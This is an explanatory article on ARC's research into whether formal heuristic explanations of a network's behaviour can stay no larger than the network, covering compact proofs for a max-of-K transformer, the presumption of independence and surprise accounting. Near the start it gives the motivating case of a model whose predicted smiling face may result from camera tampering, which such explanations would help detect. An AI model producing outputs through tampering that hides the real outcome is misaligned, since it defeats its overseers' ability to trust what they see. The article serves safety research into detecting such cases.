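# Can an explanation of a neural network's behaviour be kept no larger than the network itself?

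## What it would mean for an explanation to be no larger than the network

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Engineers choose the general form of the function, and a training procedure then sets the parameters through many small changes that bring the network's outputs closer to the ones the engineers want. GPT-3, the language model OpenAI introduced in 2020, has 175 billion parameters. A developer who has all of them can run the model and see its output, but the list of parameters doesn't by itself explain why the model produces that output.

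Most interpretability research aims to explain a network's behaviour in a form that a person could read. Paul Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC) to work on the theory of AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their developers intend. ARC instead wants explanations written in a formal language for a computer program to use. They can be as long and as unreadable as the network itself, but not much longer. Whether explanations can always stay within that limit is an open question, partly about AI and partly about mathematics.

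ARC thinks an explanation could be useful even if nobody can read it. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* gives the example of a model that predicts what a camera will show, and often predicts a smiling human face. The model might represent a person standing in front of the camera and work out how light reflects off the face, or it might predict that someone will tamper with the camera so that it shows a picture of a face. The prediction is the same in both cases, but a sufficiently specific explanation of it would distinguish them. A program could then raise an alarm over the tampering without anyone having to follow the reasoning.

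### Networks, behaviours and explanations

The notation here follows ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025). Write θ for the list of parameters and M_θ for the function that the network computes once θ is in place. The input x is a string of n bits and the output is a number. The size of the network, |θ|, is the length of the list, in parameters or in bits. (The choice of unit matters little: at 16 bits per parameter, GPT-3 comes to 2.8 trillion bits.)

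A behaviour is a stated quantity about the network's outputs over a distribution of inputs. The standard case is the average output, E[M_θ(x)], when all 2ⁿ inputs are equally likely. Many other quantities can be written as such an average. For accuracy, we attach a checker that outputs 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and treat network and checker as a single function. The average output of that function is the network's accuracy. ARC does the same with a detector for catastrophic outputs, so that the average is the probability of a catastrophe. To get realistic inputs, such as photographs of animals, ARC puts a generative network in front that turns random bits into pictures, and counts it as part of M_θ. The parameters of all these attachments then belong to θ too.

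An explanation, π, is a formal text that describes structure in the network. An algorithm called the estimator takes θ and π as input and returns an estimate of the behaviour. In one of ARC's examples, a circuit takes 100 bits and outputs 0 or 1. A naive calculation gives an output of 1 half the time, but the true figure is about 49 per cent. If the 2¹⁰⁰ outputs were independent coin tosses, their average would differ from one half by about 4 parts in 10¹⁶, so a gap of one percentage point could not be luck. Suppose, however, that only the first ten bits affect the output. There are then only 1,024 distinct cases, and a shortfall of one percentage point in 1,024 coin tosses is unremarkable. Here π states only that the other ninety bits make no difference, and the estimator gets the figure of 49 per cent by running the 1,024 cases and counting.

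So an explanation in this sense needs to account only for the structure and can leave the accidents to computation. It is also weaker than a proof. In *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, which sets out how explanations might help catch cases like the tampered camera, ARC did not expect to prove the regularities it cared about, only to explain them "in a weaker sense", and it conceded that it had no adequate notion of explanation yet. The notion can now be tested by requiring that an estimator get good answers out of π. ARC still has not formally defined the kind of reasoning it allows the estimator, so the question of how long explanations must be is not yet fully mathematical.

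The reason for measuring π against the network is a belief about mathematics that David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, describes in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025). The belief is that every surprising mathematical statement has an explanation not much longer than the statement. A statement about a particular network has to specify the network, which generally means writing out θ, so the statement is already about |θ| long. If the belief is true, any surprising fact about the network has an explanation not much longer than |θ|.

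### Length, time to use and time to find

An explanation π has to be short, but the estimator also needs time to turn π into an answer, and a person or search procedure has to find π. It is easy to confuse a claim about one of these requirements with a claim about another, and much of the disagreement over ARC's programme depends on the differences between them.

Even if π is empty, the estimator can run any network with n-bit inputs on all 2ⁿ inputs and average the results, which gives an exact answer. If only the length of the text counted, every behaviour of every network would therefore have an explanation smaller than the network, and the claim would be worthless. This procedure takes 1,024 runs when n = 10, but about 1.3 × 10³⁰ when n = 100, which would take some 40 trillion years at a billion runs a second. The one line of text from ARC's circuit example, that only ten bits matter,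 is valuable because it cuts the job back to 1,024 runs.

One can also cheat by storing answers in advance. A table of all 2ⁿ outputs makes any question about a single input quick to answer, but for n = 100 the table is too large to store. Or π could contain only the final answer ("0.49"), which is short and takes no time to use. ARC noticed this problem in its own first attempt at a formal statement, and fixed it by requiring that the same π serve for a whole range of questions about the network, so that a single memorised number no longer helps.

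In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a researcher at ARC uses AlphaZero as an example of the trade between length and time. AlphaZero is a game-playing system that learned by playing against itself, with no human games to copy. A short program containing the rules of the games and the learning algorithm, plus the random seed used in training, determines every parameter of the finished network. This description is complete and far smaller than the network, but it is slow to use, since recovering the network from it requires repeating the training. The researcher guesses, in what he presents as a half-baked idea, that useful advice might be a series of programs, each longer than the one before and quicker to run.

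The time needed to find π is another separate matter. In the circuit with ten relevant bits, the other ninety might simply have no wires attached, which we could see easily from the design. They might also be wired throughout the circuit and cancel out for some complicated reason, as ARC allows in its description of the example. The sentence "only the first ten bits matter" would be just as short and useful in that case, but it may be very hard to discover. Trying all the inputs would confirm it, but that would require the 40-trillion-year computation we wanted to avoid.

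ARC wants an explanation to meet three limits at once. It should be about as long as θ. Using it should take no longer than estimating the behaviour to the same accuracy by running the network on random inputs, and finding it should take about as much computation as training the network did. An argument that short explanations exist supports only the limit on length, and ARC itself asks what use an explanation would be if nobody could find it.

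### How much larger is "no larger"?

Read literally, "no larger than the network" means that π has at most as many parameters as the network. Theorists usually prefer a looser bound, O(|θ|), which allows π to be as large as some fixed multiple of |θ|, with the same multiple for networks of every size. A nearly linear bound is looser still and allows an extra factor that grows very slowly, such as the logarithm of |θ|. A polynomial bound allows |θ| squared, cubed or raised to any other fixed power. The table applies these bounds to a network with the 175 billion parameters of GPT-3, with N standing for |θ|. The multiple of 10, the single logarithm and the square are illustrative choices.

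| Reading | Limit on the length of π | Length for N = 175 billion | Storage at two bytes per number |
|---|---|---|---|
| No more parameters than the network | N | 175 billion | 350 gigabytes |
| Constant multiple | 10 × N | 1.75 trillion | 3.5 terabytes |
| Nearly linear | N × log₂ N | 6.5 trillion | 13 terabytes |
| Polynomial | N² | 3 × 10²² | 61 billion terabytes |

A large company could store and perhaps even train what the first three rows describe, but not what the last row describes. The last row involves only a square, and higher-degree polynomials grow faster.

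Only the first reading constrains any particular network. The other three are claims about how π grows as networks grow, and no single example, such as GPT-3, could refute them, because a large enough constant would accommodate it. The extra factor in the nearly linear reading arises naturally. Suppose that π has to name, for each parameter, one other parameter to which it is related. Picking out one of 175 billion parameters takes 38 bits, and the number of bits rises with the logarithm of the network's size, so even a text this simple outgrows a fixed number of bits per parameter.

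ARC has used more than one of these readings. The 2022 post on explaining model behaviours started from the literal one, and *Competing with sampling* uses a size of O(|θ|). The conjecture in *A computational no-coincidence principle*, which concerns circuits rather than trained networks, requires only that the advice be polynomial in the size of the circuit and that an algorithm can check it in polynomial time. That is a reasonable standard for a conjecture about whether certain coincidences always have checkable reasons, but it is too loose to help a developer who has to pay for an explanation. A proof of the conjecture would leave open whether GPT-3's behaviour has an explanation that fits in 350 gigabytes or only one that would fill every disk on Earth. Even if true, the polynomial version is therefore some way short of what ARC needs.

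### The hope as Christiano stated it in 2022

When Christiano wrote the 2022 post, ARC planned to make the notion of explanation formal, find explanations for important behaviours, and check whether a given instance of a behaviour happens for the reason in the explanation. He had some intuition for why the first and last steps should be possible, but "no simple intuitive story" for finding explanations, which he called the natural candidate for the plan's main technical risk.

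In a simple version of the hope, he wrote that one might use at most 175 billion parameters to specify an argument for a plainly stated behaviour of GPT-3, such as the correlation between the words "happy" and "smile" in its output. He did not expect anyone to read the argument, and thought that finding an explanation people can understand is probably a good deal harder than finding any explanation at all. The size mattered to him because training had already searched through settings of 175 billion parameters and found a good one, so a similar search might also be able to learn an argument of that size alongside the network. *Competing with sampling* keeps π short for much the same reason, so that each step of learning is about as quick for the explanation as for the network.

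In the same post, Christiano called the literal version not quite plausible because of a counterexample from the Game of Life, a simple grid simulation. He did consider it plausible that finding an explanation should be no harder than finding the network and running it. This claim limits the difficulty of the search rather than the length of the explanation. An explanation could therefore be longer than the network if it were easy enough to find, but a short one that took too long to find would not qualify. He supported the claim by noting that he and his colleagues had not yet found a clear counterexample, and he did not overstate that evidence.

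ARC's hope has since become stricter. Christiano's version had an argument for one behaviour, so on a plain reading a thousand behaviours might need a thousand arguments, each as large as GPT-3. In a 2026 reply beneath *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a researcher who had recently returned to ARC said that, for a structured network with a trillion parameters, ARC now hopes for a single explanation of roughly a trillion parameters that covers typical questions about the network. A very specific question, one that takes n bits to pick out, may need another n bits of advice. For a page-long question, that is a few tens of thousands of bits, which is negligible next to a trillion parameters. The newer version is more ambitious, but it has the advantage of being easier to refute, because the explanation can no longer be tailored to the one behaviour being tested.

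Even so, Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, reports that his colleagues usually gave the ambitious plan as a whole a 10 to 20 per cent chance of success. He himself put it at about zero. Not all of that doubt is about the length of explanations, but the disagreements about length come down to three positions. The first, ARC's working hypothesis, is that short explanations exist for whatever a network computes and that a search running alongside training can find them. The second is that some behaviours need explanations far longer than the network, or have no explanation at all. The third is that short explanations exist but no efficient procedure will find them.

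## The presumption of independence, and why proofs run longer

An explanation π could be a mathematical proof. Formal languages for proofs and programs that check them already exist, so nobody would first have to settle what counts as an explanation. But proofs about networks tend to be very long, because a proof has to cover every part of the network that could affect the behaviour, including the many parts that turn out not to.

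Suppose that ten of a network's internal quantities produce the useful part of its output, and that another 990 each add or subtract 0.01. If the signs of these small contributions are unrelated, they typically come to about 0.3 in total. If the signs were all the same, the total would be 9.9, which could easily be larger than the useful part. To prove that the output is right, we must either allow for an error of 9.9 or show that the contributions never add up to that much. Often the only reason they don't is that nothing connects their signs, and that is hard to turn into a proof.

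Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, give the extreme case of a complicated function f that turns every whole number into 0 or 1, with no apparent pattern and no bias towards 0. It is almost certainly true that, for every N above 100, more than 1 per cent of the first N values are 1s, since about half of them should be. This claim could fail only if f had some special structure, but a proof would also need some special structure to work with. If f has none, the claim is true but nobody can prove it. They suspect that most mathematics is like this, and that mathematicians seldom notice because they work in areas where they can find proofs. For a network, running it on every input always gives a proof, so the question is how much shorter a proof can be.

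### The length of proofs about a small transformer

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, using networks small enough to check completely. ARC funded the project. The researchers trained a very small transformer, the kind of network behind GPT-3, to read four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest, a task known as max-of-K, here with K = 4. The network has a single attention head, a component that sets how much weight each of the four numbers gets in the output. Going by the dimensions in the paper, it has 8,320 parameters. Four numbers was the longest input for which the researchers could feasibly run every possible combination, about 16.8 million in all. They trained 151 copies from different random starting points, with an average accuracy of 99.92 per cent.

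The researchers then analysed one copy in detail, and measurements on the others agreed with what they found. The attention head gives larger numbers more weight, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up, and copies whatever it gives weight to into the output. The rest is close to noise. For example, the attention scores also depend slightly on each number's position in the list. With that dependence deleted, average accuracy was 99.93 per cent, so the dependence does nothing useful, but a proof about the original network still has to limit the harm it could do.

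Each of their proofs has two parts. One is a program that calculates a lower bound on accuracy from the parameters, and the other is a general argument that the program never overstates the accuracy of any network of this design. The general argument is much shorter than the parameter list. The record of the calculation takes up nearly all the space, so Gross and colleagues measured a proof's length by the arithmetic operations in it. (For a heuristic explanation, the same operations would count towards the estimator's running time instead of the length of π, so one should be careful in comparing the two.)

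The researchers devised 102 proof strategies. The one that takes the most computation runs every input. The "cubic" proof uses the fact that, in this design, a network that is right on certain simpler inputs, with at most three different numbers in each, must also be right on the full input. The number of cases then grows with the cube of the vocabulary size instead of its fourth power. In the other hundred, the researchers replaced parts of the network with simplified versions and assumed that whatever the simplification left out took its most harmful value. The table shows five of the results, averaged over the 151 copies, with the amount of computation rounded to the nearest power of two.

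| Proof strategy | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ (2.1 million) | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, with a cheaper treatment of the attention scores | 2²¹ (2.1 million) | 31.6% |
| Sub-cubic, with only a standard matrix approximation for the path that bypasses the attention head | 2²¹ (2.1 million) | 0.0003% |

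The cubic proof saves a lot of computation while lowering the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points. With further savings, the guarantees weaken quickly. A proof that takes 2.1 million operations still uses about 250 per parameter, and the best guarantee in the table for that many operations is nearly 30 points below the network's actual accuracy.

The main obstacle to shorter proofs arose in calculating the attention scores. This means multiplying several matrices (grids of numbers) together, and the product is very nearly a single simple pattern, about 620 times as strong as the next strongest. Replacing the product with that pattern introduces only a small error, but the multiplication itself takes a lot of computation. Simplifying each matrix beforehand would take less, and each simplification also introduces only a small error. But the researchers didn't know how these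 errors combined, so they had to allow for the worst combination, which was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, and the resulting proof guaranteed nothing useful.

Gross and colleagues call these "compounding structureless errors". They speculate that there is often no short, human-readable reason why such errors don't build up from layer to layer. Their network has one layer, and a deeper one would give worst-case allowances for error more chances to multiply. One remedy they suggest is to accept heuristic guarantees about the typical case instead of requiring guarantees about the worst case.

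Their results also give some support to the hope for short explanations. They counted how many numbers are still needed to describe the network's behaviour completely, given the structure that a proof relies on. The count is about a billion for the proof that runs every input and about 16,000 for the cubic proof. For the proofs that take less compute, it is between 4,000 and 8,000, which is no more than the network's own parameter count. So proofs that relied on knowing more of the structure tended to be shorter. Among proofs of the same length, the guarantee was tighter for the copies that the simplified account fitted better. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes compact proofs as a general way to grade any account of a network's mechanism for accuracy and simplicity.

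A proof can get much shorter if someone finds the right structure. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied transformers that add two numbers as if on a clock with 59 hours. Earlier researchers had explained most of this kind of network, but they could describe its layer of 512 neurons only by running every input. Yip's team found that each neuron responds mainly to a wave of one frequency, shifted by its own angle, and passes on a wave shifted by twice that angle. Adding up the neurons' outputs then amounts to adding up the areas of thin rectangles under a curve. This approximates an integral, which has an exact formula that peaks at the right answer. The error depends on how steep the curve is and how evenly the angles are spaced, so one can bound it by going through the neurons once, without running any inputs.

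This gives a proven bound in time linear in the number of parameters, the O(|θ|) that ARC wants. Yip and colleagues regard this as the fastest one could hope for. However, the bound concerns the output of that one layer, not the accuracy of the whole network, and their standard for precision is low, since they count a bound as meaningful if its relative error is below 100 per cent. They also needed an unusually neat formula inside the network, and there is no such formula behind the noise that caused problems for the max-of-K proofs.

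### Guessing that unrelated things are unrelated

Mathematicians often make confident estimates of quantities that they can't prove anything about. Many of these estimates rely on a rule that Christiano and colleagues call the presumption of independence. If we know the averages of X and Y but not how they are related, we estimate the average of their product as E[X] × E[Y]. Likewise, we estimate the probability that events A and B both happen as P(A) × P(B). If somebody later points out a relation between them, we revise the estimate. The mathematician Terence Tao had set out nearly the same rule in 2012, and Christiano and colleagues don't claim to have invented it. They wanted to know whether it could be made as precise as the rules of proof.

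The main example is twin primes, pairs of prime numbers that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. A random whole number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. If we presume that "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" are independent, both hold with probability about 1/(ln N)², so there should be about N/(ln N)² twin primes up to N. Between 10,000 and 10,100, for example, the estimate is about one pair. The estimate for pairs up to N grows without limit as N grows, so there should be infinitely many. Most mathematicians believe this, but nobody has proved it.

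The same reasoning gives the same estimate for primes that differ by one, but 2 and 3 are the only such pair, because one of any two neighbouring numbers is even. Once we notice this, we drop the estimate. For twin primes, evenness raises the estimate, because if x is an odd prime then x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. Divisibility by 3, 5 and so on lowers it somewhat, and all the known corrections together raise the original estimate by about 30 per cent. Another correction could still turn up. The estimate's probabilities cover the chance that the count is a little high or low by luck, but not the chance that we have missed a relation.

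A missed relation can be hard to find. The equation a³ + b³ = c³ has no solutions in positive whole numbers, but the presumption of independence predicts infinitely many, with a probability of 100 per cent. The estimate fails because it misses an identity that turns any solution into an infinite family of larger ones. A careful argument shows that every large solution must arise from a smaller one in this way, so if there are no small solutions there are none at all. The presumption does better on a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴, where it predicts infinitely many solutions, very thinly spread. Euler conjectured in 1769 that this equation has no solutions, and Noam Elkies disproved the conjecture in 1988. The smallest solution has a d of 422,481.

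To estimate how often the rule works, Christiano and colleagues looked at a random sample from Wikipedia's list of 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory, and judged that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than 75 per cent of the conjectures. They warn against taking the figure too seriously, since they had no formal standard for what should convince them. People have also had much longer to find the relations that matter in number theory than to find those inside a trained network.

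The rule also applies outside number theory. In another of the paper's examples, 15 balls move on a frictionless pool table, all starting in the left half, and we want the probability that most of them will be in the left half 20 seconds later. A full description of the table takes 60 numbers, and the distribution over them soon becomes hopelessly complicated. If we treat the balls as independent, we only need to follow the distribution over the four numbers that describe one ball, and the answer comes out extremely close to 50 per cent. A proof would have to rule out every way the balls could organise themselves. For a large enough system, the paper points out, that would include proving that life is unlikely to evolve in it.

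### A worked example with three inputs

A heuristic explanation is one that relies on the presumption of independence. We can see how it works on a small logic circuit, (x₁ AND x₂) AND (x₂ AND x₃). Each input is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and an AND gate outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1.

The simplest estimator goes through the circuit gate by gate and treats the inputs to each gate as independent. Christiano and colleagues call this mean propagation when the circuit adds and multiplies numbers, and it works the same way for logic gates. Each input here has a mean of 1/2, so each of the two inner gates gets 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, and the outer gate gets 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16. The true answer is 1/8, because the circuit outputs 1 only when all three inputs are 1, which is one of eight possible combinations.

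The estimate is too low because both inner gates read x₂. An explanation needs to include only this fact. The estimator can then take the two values of x₂ separately. If x₂ is 0, the output is 0. If x₂ is 1, the inner gates pass on x₁ and x₃, which are independent, so the output is 1 with probability 1/4. The average of 0 and 1/4 is 1/8, which is the correct probability.

We can get the same correction from the covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together. For any two quantities A and B,

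E[AB] = E[A] × E[B] + Cov(A, B).

The two inner gates have a covariance of 1/16, which comes entirely from x₂, and 1/16 + 1/16 = 1/8. Covariance propagation does this systematically, by carrying along an estimated covariance for every pair of quantities as well as a mean for each one. It can still go wrong, because multiplying two quantities generally creates interactions among three or more, and covariances describe only pairs. For these, the method assumes that the quantities follow a joint bell curve. (Cumulant propagation is an extension that tracks the larger interactions too.)

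Covariances make a big difference even in very simple cases. If z is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, mean propagation estimates the average of z × z as 0 × 0 = 0. Covariance propagation gives the correct value, 1. Christiano and colleagues found that covariance propagation was often much more reasonable than mean propagation on small random circuits and shallow neural networks. They add that one can easily construct circuits on which covariance propagation does worse than making no estimate at all.

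### Why this could keep explanations short

A circuit with a million gates has about 500 billion pairs of gates. A proof of a tight bound on its output has to limit the effect of every pair, either individually or through general facts that cover many pairs at once. With the presumption of independence, π can be a list of the pairs whose covariances matter, and the estimator treats every other pair as unrelated. Even a list with one partner for every gate would be shorter than a description of the circuit, which has to include two inputs for each gate. The explanation grows only with the amount of structure in the circuit, because unrelated pairs don't have to be listed.

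This is the main reason to think that a heuristic explanation might stay within the size of the network when a proof can't. It doesn't show that the important relations are always few enough to list. It also depends on having an estimator that can work from a partial list. Christiano and colleagues found that the obvious one, which tracks only selected correlations, could produce impossible results, such as a negative average for a square or a probability outside 0 to 1.

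For example, let X, Y and Z be three copies of the same quantity, with mean 0 and variance 1. If π lists the pair X and Y and the pair Y and Z, but leaves out X and Z, the estimator uses a covariance of 1 for each listed pair and 0 for the missing one. It then calculates the average of (X − Y + Z)² as 3 − 2 − 2 + 0 = −1. A square cannot have a negative average, and the true value is 1. The two listed relations imply the third, so the default covariance of 0 was wrong for the missing pair. We could repair this by adding X and Z to the list, but if every chain of relations needs all its consequences written out, the list could get far longer than the circuit. The researchers made it their priority in 2022 to find a method that avoids such contradictions.

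### A heuristic estimate for max-of-K

Wu (2024), in *max of k Heuristic Estimator*, tried the heuristic approach on the task that Gross and his colleagues used for their proofs. The network has the same one-layer design but reads ten numbers instead of four. The ten numbers are all distinct, which leaves about 5.5 × 10¹⁷ possible inputs, too many to run them all. Wu set out to estimate the network's "soft accuracy", the average probability it assigns to the right answer.

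For each possible value of the largest number, the estimator first works out how the attention scores are distributed, both for the largest number and for the others. This step is exact except for the rounding introduced by storing each distribution as ten averages, one for each tenth of the distribution. The estimator then applies the presumption of independence, treating the ten scores as unrelated when it combines them into attention weights. It makes the same assumption about the four terms that add up to the network's score for each answer. From the answer scores it calculates the probability of the right answer, and it averages that probability over all possible values of the largest number. The calculation took about three seconds on Wu's computer.

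For a thoroughly trained network with a soft accuracy of 0.99990, the estimate was 0.99992. A guess of 1 would have been off by only 0.0001, so this was an easy test. The network puts about 1 part in 10,000 of its probability on wrong answers, and the estimate of 0.8 parts was about a fifth too low. For a harder test, Wu made the network less accurate by adding random noise to every parameter, and repeated this 100 times. These estimates were about 2.5 percentage points too high on average.

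The proofs use four numbers and plain accuracy, while the estimate uses ten numbers and soft accuracy, so we can't compare their figures directly. In both, the computation needed grows with the cube of the vocabulary size. The cubic proof guaranteed 95.3 per cent accuracy for networks whose real accuracy was 99.92 per cent, a gap of 4.6 points, while the estimate for the well-trained network was off by 0.002 points. However, the proof's guarantee is never higher than the real accuracy. The heuristic estimate was too high in both of Wu's tests, and the method sets no limit on its error.

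The length of the explanation is less clear. In a footnote, Wu suggests that π might be a fixed amount of information specifying how the estimator should rearrange the algebra, possibly followed by all of the calculations worked through. Without the calculations π would be tiny, but including them would bring it closer to the length of a proof. In this experiment, π and the estimator were a single program that Wu had designed for the task, so the experiment doesn't show how long π would have to be for a general estimator. *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks* (Wu, 2025) later developed a family of estimators that follow activations through a network in this way.

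### What a general estimator would have to satisfy

Anyone can check a proof against the rules of logic, but there is no agreed set of rules for heuristic arguments. Christiano and colleagues listed six properties that a good estimator should have:

- Its estimate of a known constant is that constant.
- Its estimate of a sum is the sum of its estimates, and likewise when the terms have fixed multipliers.
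- Given a proof that a quantity is not negative, it never again gives a negative estimate for it, whatever other arguments it receives.
- An irrelevant argument doesn't change the estimate.
- Neither does repeating arguments or changing their order.
- If no argument relates two quantities, the estimate of their product is the product of the estimates.

These demands are modest but easy to violate. Consider an estimator that accepts only proofs of upper and lower limits, and returns the midpoint between the best limits so far. Let A and B each be 0 or 1, with definitions too complicated for us to prove anything more about them. Exactly one of the products AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B) must equal 1, so the four estimates should add up to 1. But we can prove only that each product lies between 0 and 1, so the estimator returns 1/2 for each, and the estimates add up to 2.

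The authors knew of no estimator with all six properties. They also believed that any fully precise estimator then available would accept bad arguments for false conclusions along with good ones. The paper's main question, which they left open, was whether an estimator could accept the intuitively valid arguments without the spurious ones.

It is hard even to say which estimators should count. Averaging a circuit's outputs over random inputs fits the paper's definition of a heuristic estimator, but it doesn't explain why the circuit behaves as it does. The authors wanted estimators that work forward from the circuit's structure, but they couldn't define this requirement formally. Banning randomness wouldn't enforce it, because an estimator could still use test inputs generated by a fixed rule that merely look random.

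Two good arguments can also give conflicting answers. One of the paper's examples is to estimate the total weight of all the round trips that visit each point exactly once in a set of points joined by weighted links. We can estimate this from the links that leave each point or from the links that arrive at it, and the two estimates can differ greatly, even in sign. When the authors merged them by using the presumption of independence again, the merged estimate was better in many cases, but it did much worse than a crude guess when a few links carried most of the weight. They traced the failure to a relation they had overlooked, and correcting for it typically gave a better estimate than either of the original two. This supports their belief that a bad estimate usually has a discoverable cause. But people found the cause by thinking about the problem, and a formal estimator would need a general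 rule for combining arguments.

Two years later, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, proposed the further requirement that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. Their example is the sum of twenty digits, the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102, and so on up to √120. With no information about a digit, the best estimate for it is 4.5, so the estimate for the sum is 90. A proof that the first digit is 5 raises this to 90.5, and a proof that the second is 4 brings it back to 90. Once every digit has been proved, the estimate equals the true sum, 78. The estimator should never be able to predict which way the next proof will move its estimate, because the estimate should already include any change it can predict.

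Write Π for a set of arguments, Π′ for some smaller selection from it, and G(Y | Π) for the estimate of Y given Π. The requirement is then

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′).

If the estimator is given only Π′ and must estimate the answer it would give with all of Π, that estimate should equal its current answer. A related condition is that the remaining error in an estimate should look unrelated to any other estimate available from the same arguments.

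Christiano and colleagues point out the weakness of these conditions. An estimator could satisfy the equation by recognising questions of this form and copying out the required answer. The conditions also do little to determine what it should estimate for a simple circuit, because they concern its estimates of its own output. They therefore tried a version that can be tested from outside, in which the errors must average out to zero over a known collection of problems and be uncorrelated with certain simple predictors. For the expected product of several related bell-curve quantities, they showed that computing an accurate linear estimate is #P-hard, which means at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a large logic puzzle. For the permanent, a certain sum of products of a matrix's entries, they could meet the condition, but the resulting estimator sometimes gave negative answers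 for matrices with only positive entries. They concluded that the testable version is unlikely to succeed. Their paper made it clearer what a reasonable estimator should look like, but didn't supply one.

Even if we had such an estimator, someone could mislead it by showing it only some of the true arguments. Suppose a sum has a hundred terms, fifty equal to +1 and fifty equal to −1, and the default estimate for each term is 0. The estimate for the sum is then 0, which is correct. If someone supplies proofs for only the fifty positive terms, the estimate rises to 50. Proofs for the negative terms would correct this, but they would double the length of π. According to the 2022 paper, valid arguments will sometimes make even an ideal estimator less accurate, and a person who looks for misleading arguments will usually find some.

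The search that ARC hopes to run alongside training could unintentionally select misleading arguments. If it keeps whatever brings the estimate closer to a target figure, it may collect many true facts that happen to help, instead of the real reason for the behaviour. One safeguard would be to limit the total surprise of the steps in an explanation, with the limit set roughly by the number of parameters in the network. Wu had not worked out the full total for the max-of-K estimate, but strongly suspected that it would exceed the limit.

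## Surprise accounting: measuring an explanation in bits

To limit the surprise in an explanation, we need a way to count it. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* proposed one in 2024. It relies on the usual measure from information theory, in which an event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise. A fair coin that lands heads gives 1 bit, and ten heads in a row give 10 bits. The total for an explanation has two parts:

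total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise of the behaviour given the explanation

The first term counts how often part of the explanation is true for no apparent reason. If π includes a fact about the network that had an even chance of being false, that adds 1 bit. The second term measures how unlikely the behaviour remains when the estimator uses π.

ARC compares the two terms to the length of a proof and the tightness of its bound. The shorter max-of-K proofs guaranteed less accuracy, and there is no obvious way to decide whether the shorter length justified the weaker guarantee. Surprise accounting measures both terms in bits, so we can add them. A fact is worth including in π if it reduces the second term by more than it increases the first.

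Statisticians make a similar trade with the Bayesian information criterion, a score for choosing between models of the same data. For a model with k adjustable parameters and n data points, the score in bits is

(k/2) × log₂ n + log₂(1/L),

where L is the probability that the best-fitting version of the model gives to the data. (The usual formula is twice this, in natural logarithms.) With a million data points, each extra parameter costs about 10 bits, so it has to make the data at least 2¹⁰ times as probable to be worth adding.

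### A circuit that always outputs TRUE

ARC illustrates the method on a circuit with eight inputs, each TRUE or FALSE. The circuit has a top half and a bottom half, which both read all eight inputs. In each half, four gates combine the inputs in pairs, two more combine the results, and a seventh gives the output of that half. A final gate combines the two halves. Every gate is an AND or an OR, and any input to a gate may have a NOT on it, which swaps TRUE and FALSE. The gates and NOTs look random, but the circuit outputs TRUE for all 256 possible combinations of inputs.

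With no explanation, the first term is 0. Each output has an even chance of being FALSE, so the second term is 256 bits, one for each case a brute-force proof would have to check.

The simplest explanation is that the final gate is an OR. It could equally have been an AND, so specifying this takes 1 bit. An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three times out of four, so the remaining surprise falls to 256 × log₂(1/0.75), or 106.25 bits. The total is about 107.25 bits. This explanation is far from a proof, since it leaves a one in four chance of FALSE on every input.

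The next explanation also uses a pattern in the NOTs. Each gate input in the top half has a counterpart in the bottom half. In the first layer, exactly one input of each pair has a NOT, and in every later layer either both have one or neither does. There are 15 pairs, including the two inputs to the final gate, so the pattern adds 15 bits to the 1 bit for the OR.

The two halves therefore tend to disagree. In the first layer, each gate input is the opposite of its counterpart, a correlation of −1. If the gates they feed are of different types, one AND and one OR, the outputs are opposite too. If the gates are of the same type, the correlation disappears on average. Since we haven't yet noticed any pattern in the gates, we expect half the pairs to differ, so the correlation halves at each layer, to −0.5, −0.25 and finally −0.125. The chance that both inputs to the final OR are FALSE falls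 from 0.25 to 0.25 × (1 − 0.125), so the chance of TRUE rises to 0.78125. The remaining surprise is 256 × log₂(1/0.78125), about 91.17 bits. The total is 107.17 bits, so adding 15 bits to the explanation has barely lowered it.

The last fact is that wherever the top half has an AND, the bottom half has an OR, and vice versa. This takes 7 bits to state, one for each pair of gates, and it means the correlation stays at −1 all the way through. By De Morgan's laws, NOT (A AND B) is the same as (NOT A) OR (NOT B), so the bottom half is exactly the negation of the top half. One of the two is always TRUE, so the OR of both is also always TRUE, and no surprise remains.

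| What π points out | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise given the explanation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOTs | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of ANDs and ORs | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The best explanation here is a proof, but that won't be true in general. For a circuit that computes a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input so thoroughly that the output looks random, ARC expects no explanation to do better than treating the output as random.

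The 23-bit explanation is about half the size of a description of the circuit, if we take the wiring as given. ARC doesn't make this comparison, but we can make it from ARC's description. The circuit has 15 gates, each an AND or an OR, and 30 gate inputs, each with or without a NOT, so specifying them all takes 45 bits. π leaves out the other 22 bits because they could have had any values without affecting the behaviour.

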